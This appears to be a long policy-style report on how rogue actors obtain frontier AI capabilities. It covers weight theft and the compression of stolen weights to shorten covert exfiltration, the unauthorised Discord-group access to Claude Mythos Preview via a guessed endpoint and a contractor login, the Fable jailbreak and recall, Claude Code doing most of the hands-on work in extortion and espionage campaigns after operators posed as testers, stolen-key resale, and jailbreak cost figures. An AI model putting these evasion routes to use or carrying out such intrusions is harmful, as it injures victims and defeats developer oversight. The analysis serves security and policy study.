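The budgets Zhang collected allow a rough comparison with rogue actors. Most of the terrorist plots cost less than $50,000, which falls between the second and third classes. Conti's skill puts it in the third class, though it could spend more. Aum Shinrikyo had enough money for the fourth class but nothing like a state's hacking infrastructure. A laboratory that truly met level 3 could therefore expect to keep out most rogue actors. Levels 4 and 5 matter mainly because a state might steal a model and then lose it or pass it on.

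RAND puts disgruntled employees in level 3, alongside terrorists and criminal hackers, because access to the building makes up for a lack of money. The experts disagreed widely about what states could do but generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

The levels describe attackers by their people, time and money, and AI lets attackers do more with each. In 2024 RAND gave $500,000 as an example estimate of the cost of a working attack on the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each, though the comparison is loose because the model started from published fixes. Still, a criminal group can probably now do some things that RAND's experts thought only states could do, although AI also lowers costs for defenders.

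Laboratories are not ready for level 5, the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at writing detailed requirements for it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. A strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. The list also includes tamper-resistant hardware for guarding weights, which engineers still have to design. Some of the team work for Irregular, which sells security testing to laboratories and could profit from the recommendations, but others share their view that a company can't hold off a determined state by itself.

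### Thefts that have become public

Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. They presumably mean theft from the leading AI companies, since intruders had clearly stolen weights from NovelAI.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Later that month, intruders broke into a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes Fireworks' finding that "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts were compromised. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese technology site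 DoNews, reports that the compromised material included unfinished model weights from a few customers.

Those models were probably adaptations of open-weight ones, and nobody has suggested that any was near the frontier. The intruders' motive may be more informative. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that wanted money, and Fireworks linked the attack to a trade in stolen access to AI models. Such a group can sell a working login more easily than a very large file of weights. The people who used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission in 2026 also got access but no weights.

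No leading laboratory has confirmed a theft of its weights since Bengio and colleagues wrote, but a state could be holding stolen weights now without the public knowing. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and well-resourced intruders often stay inside a network for years before anyone notices. Stolen weights would help most rogue actors if someone published them, but it is much harder to believe that someone has published a leading closed model unnoticed.

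### Getting the file out

The size of a leading model's weights gives them some protection. They can take up several terabytes, and RAND expected this to make copying them easier to detect or prevent.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that this protection is weaker than it looks. They estimate that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink it to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of its size, which could cut a covert transfer from months to days.

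Compressing the weights shortens the transfer, which gives the defender less time to notice. If the chance of detection is d each day, the chance of getting through T days unnoticed is (1 − d)^T. If d were 2 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 120-day transfer would go unnoticed 9 percent of the time and a four-day transfer 92 percent. Brown and colleagues assume a d of only 0.1 percent, which would let even the 120-day transfer go unnoticed 89 percent of the time. Compression therefore helps a thief most against a company that monitors closely, because a slow transfer from a careless company would probably succeed anyway.

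The evidence that model weights can be compressed to a sixteenth of their size is much better than the evidence for a hundredth. One small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 54.9 on a general knowledge exam after sixteenfold compression and repair training, against 56.5 before. But a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at only about tenfold compression, with much less repair training. The higher compression figures rest on measurements suggesting that very large models compress better, and the researchers did not test how well those models worked afterwards. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works on a model with a trillion parameters. The researchers also assumed that the thief was already inside the server, and breaking in takes most of the effort.

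Brown and colleagues tested three defences. One was to train a model so that its weights compress badly, which raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 percent. Another was to alter the weights at intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. A thief who knew about this defence could undo much of it for a single layer of the model, but reassembling the whole model was much harder.

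Watermarking did best. The researchers took no more than a tenth of a second to hide a record of the time and place in the weights, and they could still read it after further training. They did not test it against a thief who was trying to remove it. A watermark helps the company find out where a copy came from if the copy turns up, but it does not prevent theft. It is therefore more useful against someone who publishes a stolen model than against a state that keeps it secret.

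Companies can also limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Brown and colleagues call this one of the simplest and most effective measures, and their estimates assume that the company already does it.

### Two incidents in October 2026

On September 30, 2026, someone at OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which, according to the FBI, filmed one of the company's engineers coming in to check behind the television. OpenAI fired the engineer, and the FBI arrested the engineer on October 9. The engineer is charged with secretly intercepting conversations, and the criminal complaint does not explain what the recordings were for.

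OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. A microphone can pick up the training know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want laboratories to protect, but not the weights themselves. If the allegations are true, the case supports the RAND experts' worry about insiders, but it is more relevant to how cheaply outsiders could build their own models than to the theft of existing ones.

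Later in October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems. They were working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how the company's AI agents got in through another company's software in under 12 hours. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, cites the Washington Post and adds that the researchers reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models.

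The companies disagree about what this proved. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies, since weaknesses in ordinary office software had exposed one of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that it never accessed model weights, AI system code or customers' conversations. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

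The headline figure of 12 hours thus leaves out the days of failure before it. But Anthropic's account doesn't show that the weights were safe from these intruders either. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, which a real thief would not do. A thief could also use staff records and internal chats to choose whom to bribe or impersonate, and several of RAND's 38 routes begin with bribery or impersonation.

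### Running a stolen model

A thief who got the file out would need enough memory to hold it. Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes, but people who run models often round the numbers to one byte or half a byte at some cost in quality. At $40,000 for an H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the minimum for a model with a trillion parameters is:

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | H100 chips | Price of the chips |
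|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 terabytes | 25 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 terabyte | 13 | $520,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes | 7 | $280,000 |

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and chips usually come in servers of eight, so one server, with about $320,000 worth of chips, would be a realistic minimum for the most compressed version. Renting is far cheaper for a short job. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $17,500 a month, so a group with $50,000 could run the model for nearly three months. The leading closed models may well be larger, but their developers don't publish the sizes.

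The thief would still have work to do. The file contains only numbers, and according to RAND a thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. A thief might infer it from the structure of the weights or steal it separately. Developers who publish weights normally also provide the architecture and make sure that common software can run the model. If the thief had compressed the file heavily, the model would also need training to repair the damage, which takes several times as much memory as running it. Conti could probably have hired people to do all this, but Zhang's microbiology student would have to wait for somebody else to do it and share the result.

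### Keep it or publish it

Whether a stolen model spreads further depends mostly on who stole it. A state that has stolen a leading model has good reasons to keep it secret. Publishing it would give it to the state's rivals and to armed groups that might attack the state. It would also alert the company, which could then fix the security flaw the state hoped to use to steal the next model. A watermark might also show where and when the copy was made.

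States can't always secure what they have, though. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that were severely breached despite spending heavily on security. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency. About a month later, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that disrupted hospitals across Britain. Many users had not installed the fix that Microsoft had already released for the underlying flaw, but a published model has no equivalent fix.

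Criminals and disaffected insiders are more likely to publish. Ransomware gangs routinely threaten to post stolen files unless the victim pays, and they have to carry out the threat sometimes if they want the next victim to believe it. An insider with a grievance or a belief in open AI may want publication for its own sake. For most rogue actors, then, the figure to worry about is the chance of a theft multiplied by the chance that the thief publishes. If three laboratories each had a 2 percent annual chance of theft, and a quarter of thieves published, the chance of a public leak within five years would be about 7 percent, compared with 26 percent for any theft. (These figures are invented too.)

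If even one thief published a model's stolen weights, they would spread as LLaMA's did. Skilled users would remove the refusals and get the model running on common software, and it would then be about as available as an open release. The main difference is that legitimate companies would not openly sell access to a stolen model, whereas commercial hosts offer open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 for a few dollars a task. People without hardware or technical skill would need an illegal host or a friend with a server. This would slow many of them down, though probably by less each month as illegal hosts set up.

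A leak would also matter for longer under a general restriction than it does now. If someone published a leading closed model today, rogue actors would have its hacking ability four to seven months before open-weight models caught up. With no open releases to overtake it, the leaked model could remain the best one available to them until the next leak. On the invented figures above, and counting only leaks that reach the public, the chance of a leak would reach 50 percent after about eleven years with three laboratories that each have a 2 percent annual chance, but after eleven months with the mixed group of twelve developers. How long a general restriction delayed rogue actors would therefore depend heavily on how many companies were still building such models and how well the least secure of them guarded the weights.

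## Unauthorised use of a restricted model: Claude Mythos Preview

A rogue actor may be able to use a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, one of the best hacking models in existence, from the public, and an unauthorised group was reportedly using it the same day. This is the closest case to a natural experiment on what restricting a model achieves.

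### The restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

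Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". The restriction was therefore meant to gain time, and it is fairer to judge it by whether it did so than by whether it kept the model secret forever.

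Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) notes that CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, had no access to the model, although the National Security Agency did.

### The Discord group

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. Some of them run bots that search sites such as GitHub for details that companies have left unsecured.

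One person in the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had permission to use some of them. According to Bloomberg, the group made an educated guess at Mythos Preview's online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps several leading developers train their models, had revealed details of that format. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) treats the guess as the main way in, while SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the group combined it with the contractor's credentials. SiliconANGLE's version fits Bloomberg's account better. If it is right, the contractor's login worked on a model that the contractor presumably had no permission to use.

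Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access to the model. The evidence about what the group did with it is much weaker. The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc, and that it had built simple websites and avoided hacking requests, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Bloomberg's wording suggests that the group used the source's own contractor access, which would give the source a strong reason to make the story sound harmless. The source also said that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

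The access lasted at least two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote on April 23 that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Futurism reported instead that Anthropic had found no evidence of any unauthorised access to Mythos. Futurism probably misread the same statement, since Bloomberg had watched someone use the model.

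VKTR, a technology site, noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic appears never to have published the findings of its investigation.

### Queries without weights

The group could send requests to Mythos Preview and read the answers. The weights stayed on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so the group could not copy the model, train away its refusals or keep using it after losing the login. Anthropic or the vendor could log every request and trace it to an account.

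The group apparently knew this, since it reportedly stuck to building websites to avoid attention. If so, monitoring limited what the intruders did, though it didn't keep them out. Someone running downloaded weights on a private server has no such reason to hold back.

But the monitoring may not have detected the group. Anthropic's statement refers to a report of unauthorised access, which suggests that it first heard of the group from journalists, though it may have known earlier without disclosing it. Building a simple website through an evaluator's account also looks much like an evaluator's ordinary work.

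After Anthropic revokes a user's access to a model, the user still has the answers the model has already given. An exploit is a small file that keeps working until the target's owners install a fix. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning. A criminal group with two weeks of unnoticed access could therefore have collected a stock of exploits and kept them after losing the login. Revoking access is most effective against an attacker who needs the model's help repeatedly, for example to find a way through an unfamiliar company network.

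### The June withdrawal

On June 9 Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 was available to any customer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic described Fable as about as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public two months earlier, but now relied on safeguards to block misuse of a publicly available model with similar abilities.

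The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should therefore get answers only to harmless requests near the edge of what they block.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past part of this filter, and Amazon told government officials about it on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take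 both models down.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. US senators later called the export controls an "infrequently used authority" in a letter of August 2026.

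The jailbreak was modest and consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, spotted the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Withdrawing Fable therefore did not stop anyone from getting this particular ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained.

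Officials seem to have worried less about this one technique than about the model behind it. One told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying at a June 11 hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment. More than 100 security experts disputed the danger and asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic, however, says Mythos 5 does this work more effectively than any other model.

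Some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept Mythos Preview after the US order, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that the EU had received an offer of access only days before, after weeks of negotiation.

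On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. DW reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, made this conditional on several promises, including that Anthropic would look for and address security risks. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

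### Recalling a closed model

Anthropic withdrew Fable from every customer in one evening, changed its safeguards and restored it less than three weeks later. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, the order on June 12 would not have stopped people who had already downloaded them from using the model. Anyone with the weights could also have run the model without the new classifier.

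The recall was also crude because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, let alone attackers from defenders. A hospital's security team therefore lost the model along with any criminals who were using it. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial and objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of it. A government needs legal power over a developer to force it to withdraw a closed model, and the US government would have had much less power over a foreign company.

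Sudden recalls may also drive customers towards open-weight models, because nobody else can switch off a model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own servers. CyberScoop quotes the senators' warning that companies and governments may turn to Chinese or other foreign models if access to American ones seems unreliable.

### Whether the restriction failed

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the April release "failed at its weakest link", and that getting in had taken only a contractor, a URL pattern and a guess on the first day. If the release was meant to keep Mythos Preview from everyone outside the approved list, he is clearly right. The intruders were hobbyists who got in without a sophisticated attack or, as far as anyone knows, a bribe.

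David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought that a leak was almost inevitable. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. Each additional person with access adds another chance of a leak, as each additional copy of the weights does. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China must have done so too. That is a guess, although a state's hackers have better means than the group had.

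The opposite reading compares the outcome with a public release. A popular open-weight model has millions of downloads a month, whereas the known unauthorised users of Mythos Preview would fit around a table. The true number may be higher, because the public heard about this group only when someone talked to a journalist, and a ransomware gang would have kept quiet. But suppose that a hundred other groups of ten people each also got in. That would still be only about 1,000 people. (The hundred groups are invented.)

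The number of people who gain access is a poor measure of danger, though. People who go to some trouble to reach a restricted hacking model are more likely to have a use for it than people who download a free one, and a single gang could do more damage than a thousand hobbyists. The restriction also affected rogue actors unequally, since most lone attackers don't know anyone who works for one of Anthropic's contractors, while Conti could have looked for such a person and offered money.

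Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the best evidence that the restriction kept criminals out. It describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used Anthropic's ordinary commercial models, and no case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model except for one attempt at distillation. This suggests that limiting Mythos to approved users and placing safeguards on Fable both had some effect. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases and could include only operations it had detected, so an intruder who avoided detection would be missing.

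By the day of Bloomberg's report, Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with the model's help. The unauthorised access did not undo that work, and if the group really only built websites, it did not reduce defenders' head start. The Next Web judged that the incident undermined the logic of a head start "without entirely defeating it". That seems about right, since some unauthorised users gained access at once, but the restriction probably kept the model from the great majority of people who would have misused it.

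In October, Anthropic gave verified security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks on security work. This helps many of the defenders whom the April list left out, but also gives intruders many more accounts to steal or borrow.

### Whether open models make the question moot

Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter republished by the legal site Lawfare, argues that it no longer matters much who can query Mythos, because everyday hacking does not require a frontier model. Open-weight models are already good enough for it and are improving quickly. Uren adds that strict safeguards on closed models won't help much either, because security testers and criminals make the same requests with different intentions. Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for everyone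 having a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. Chatham House says more mildly that restrictions will not fully prevent such technology from spreading.

Uren's evidence in June did not cover capabilities at the level of Mythos. He cited a test in which Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January, kept up with the closed models of the time on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and Kimi K3 was still weak at building exploits in July. Uren's main example of a successful criminal is a hacker who used two closed commercial models.

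Uren's forecast has held up better. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks. It is far too large to run on a desktop computer, but a criminal can rent the hardware. Uren is mostly right that a developer who withheld a model like Mythos Preview today would gain only a few months.

The strongest reply to Uren is that his argument assumes open releases, so it can't show what rogue actors would obtain without them. The battle seems unwinnable to him because companies such as Moonshot publish their weights. Without GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a criminal who wanted hacking help at the level of Mythos Preview would have needed stolen weights, a jailbreak for a closed model such as Fable, or a login like the contractor's. The jailbreak or login would have worked only until the developer noticed it.

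## Criminals using commercial AI services

In the best-documented cases of AI misuse, the attackers used a commercial service, through their own accounts or someone else's, rather than running their own models. Most of the detailed cases involve Anthropic's Claude, largely because Anthropic investigates its own users and publishes long reports on what it finds.

### Two campaigns in 2025

In mid-2025 a criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs by itself, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped the criminal move through victims' networks, and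 analysed stolen financial records to judge how much each victim could pay. It also wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

The criminal still directed the work, and had told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts, started building a classifier for this kind of activity and passed technical details to its partners. The company did not explain how it first noticed the campaign. The cost of using Claude can't have been much of an obstacle. AISI later estimated that a full attempt at a simulated network attack with an Opus model cost $85, so the smallest of these ransoms would have paid for nearly 900 attempts.

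Anthropic detected a more automated campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes.

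These operators also posed as security testers, and the deception worked long enough for them to start the campaign. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and banned accounts over the next ten days as it mapped the operation. Claude's errors had also slowed the attackers. Its output sometimes included passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so they had to check it.

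The state hackers' campaign shows that commercial accounts could support a serious operation for a while, even though the provider was watching for abuse. State hackers are not rogue actors, and this group surely had other options. But its software mostly connected Claude to freely available security tools. By 2026 anyone could download similar software, and some criminals did.

### Cases from 2026

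Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Most of those users do not appear in any published case study, and many may have achieved little. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a small number of cases in far more detail.

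Several cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

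A Russian-speaking extortionist first attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies, took about 26 gigabytes of data from one of them and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The extortionist then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed. The hobbyists who reached Mythos Preview had a contractor among them, and knowing the right person evidently helped more than hacking skill.

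The third case comes closest to the lone individual people often imagine. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking, politically motivated hacker attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The hacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14, in some cases through a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. One stolen dataset contained about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. The hacker combined the stolen data with older leaks and published a service that let users search by name for people connected to the targeted movement.

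CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's view that AI has erased the difference in skill between states and small groups. The evidence for this varies by case. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, so AI may mainly have made its affiliates faster. The hacktivist's campaign is better evidence because one person did the work of several, though that person's prior skill is unknown. Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on a wholly new kind of attack. They relied on stolen passwords, out-of-date equipment and phishing, which defenders can already resist if they have the time and staff.

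In one case outside hacking, a group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude Code for software engineering while developing guided rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

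### Stolen keys and resold access

Companies that build products on a commercial model usually connect to it with an API key, which works like a password. The provider bills the customer for any use of the key. People often leave these keys in public code, mobile apps and websites by mistake. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and other credentials.

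Someone who steals an API key can sell it, run attacks at the victim's expense, or hide their activity among the victim's ordinary requests. The hacktivist ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen keys, switching between them. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Many thieves sell the keys they steal to brokers, who supply resellers of cheap access to Claude and other models. The resellers replace each key when it stops working. Not all of their customers are criminals, since people in countries that Anthropic does not serve also want to use Claude. Customers also risk being cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" access but secretly sent requests to a different model, and its software stole buyers' real Anthropic logins for resale.

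This market helps explain why a criminal might use a closed service when strong open-weight models are free. If a stolen key cost $100 (an invented price) and worked for three weeks, access would cost less than $5 a day, and the victim would pay for the usage. Renting eight H100 chips to run a large open-weight model privately would cost about $576 a day, at the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier. A hosting company could run the same model for much less, but it would be able to see the requests.

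The market also weakens identity checks. A provider can verify every customer and still serve a criminal using a verified customer's stolen key. The provider can cancel the key once someone notices the theft, but a victim with large and irregular AI bills may take weeks to notice.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers were increasingly using AI for reconnaissance, deception and malware development in late 2025. TechAfrica News (2026), summarising Google's findings, describes a criminal chatbot service called Xanthorox that was advertised as having an independent AI but relied on commercial models. Such a service is a wrapper, a website or program that passes its users' requests to someone else's model. It gets its abilities, and usually some of its restrictions, from that model, and it stops working if the provider finds and closes the accounts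 behind it. Google responded to this kind of abuse by disabling accounts.

The same weakness affects malware that contacts an AI service during an attack. TechAfrica News gives the example of HONESTCUE, which used Google's Gemini API to generate part of its malicious code.

A seller could avoid depending on a commercial provider by running an open-weight model instead, and most buyers couldn't tell the difference. In 2026, the security company Sophos found various "AI-led" tools for sale on English-language criminal markets, several of them open source, but did not check whether they could do what the sellers claimed. An advertisement for a criminal AI is therefore poor evidence that criminals have trained a model, or even that the product works.

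### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Criminals who reach a closed model still have to get past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of attempts by the institute's experts to do this. For every system they tested, they found at least one universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request. Models jailbroken this way answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

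The time needed to find a jailbreak varied enormously. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) compared different kinds of request to the same model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques, sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models, and estimated how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given area.

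| Source | Model | Kind of request | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Earlier of two models released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Davies | One model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Davies | The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
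| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Grok 4.5 | Hacking | $24 |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Grok 4.5 | All areas tested | $58 |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All areas tested | Under $300 |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | All areas tested | None found; probably over $14,000 |

AISI tested two models released at different times, as several companies were adding new layers of protection against biological misuse. A publicly known jailbreak worked on the earlier model, but the testers had to invent a new one for the later model. A novice would presumably take much longer than seven hours. Hacking requests are harder to block without also blocking legitimate security work, which may be why most recorded criminal successes are in hacking.

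More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found that ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance seems to depend on how much the developer spends on safeguards. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to a summary of Davies' talk.

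The dollar figures measure how hard it was to find a jailbreak with one toolkit. They are not market prices, and an expert who learned from each failure could do better. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's toolkit, so the $14,000 estimate is no guarantee against jailbreaks.

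As with leaks of weights, the least protected model that is good enough for the job matters most. For an attack that Grok 4.5 could support, the relevant figure in July was $24, regardless of what Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on their safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable models still matter for attacks that only those models can support. They also delay the point at which such help becomes cheap and widely available. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer".

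Searching for a jailbreak in a closed model is also risky, because the developer can ban users who send thousands of forbidden requests and can block jailbreaks it learns about.

### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, ran a simpler test in 2026. It asked 27 models for help with 26 kinds of terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each prompt was a single question with no jailbreak or follow-up. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help, beyond what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar time.

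The models refused 57 percent of requests outright. For another 15 percent, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. They refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained the models most heavily to refuse the kinds of requests they expected.

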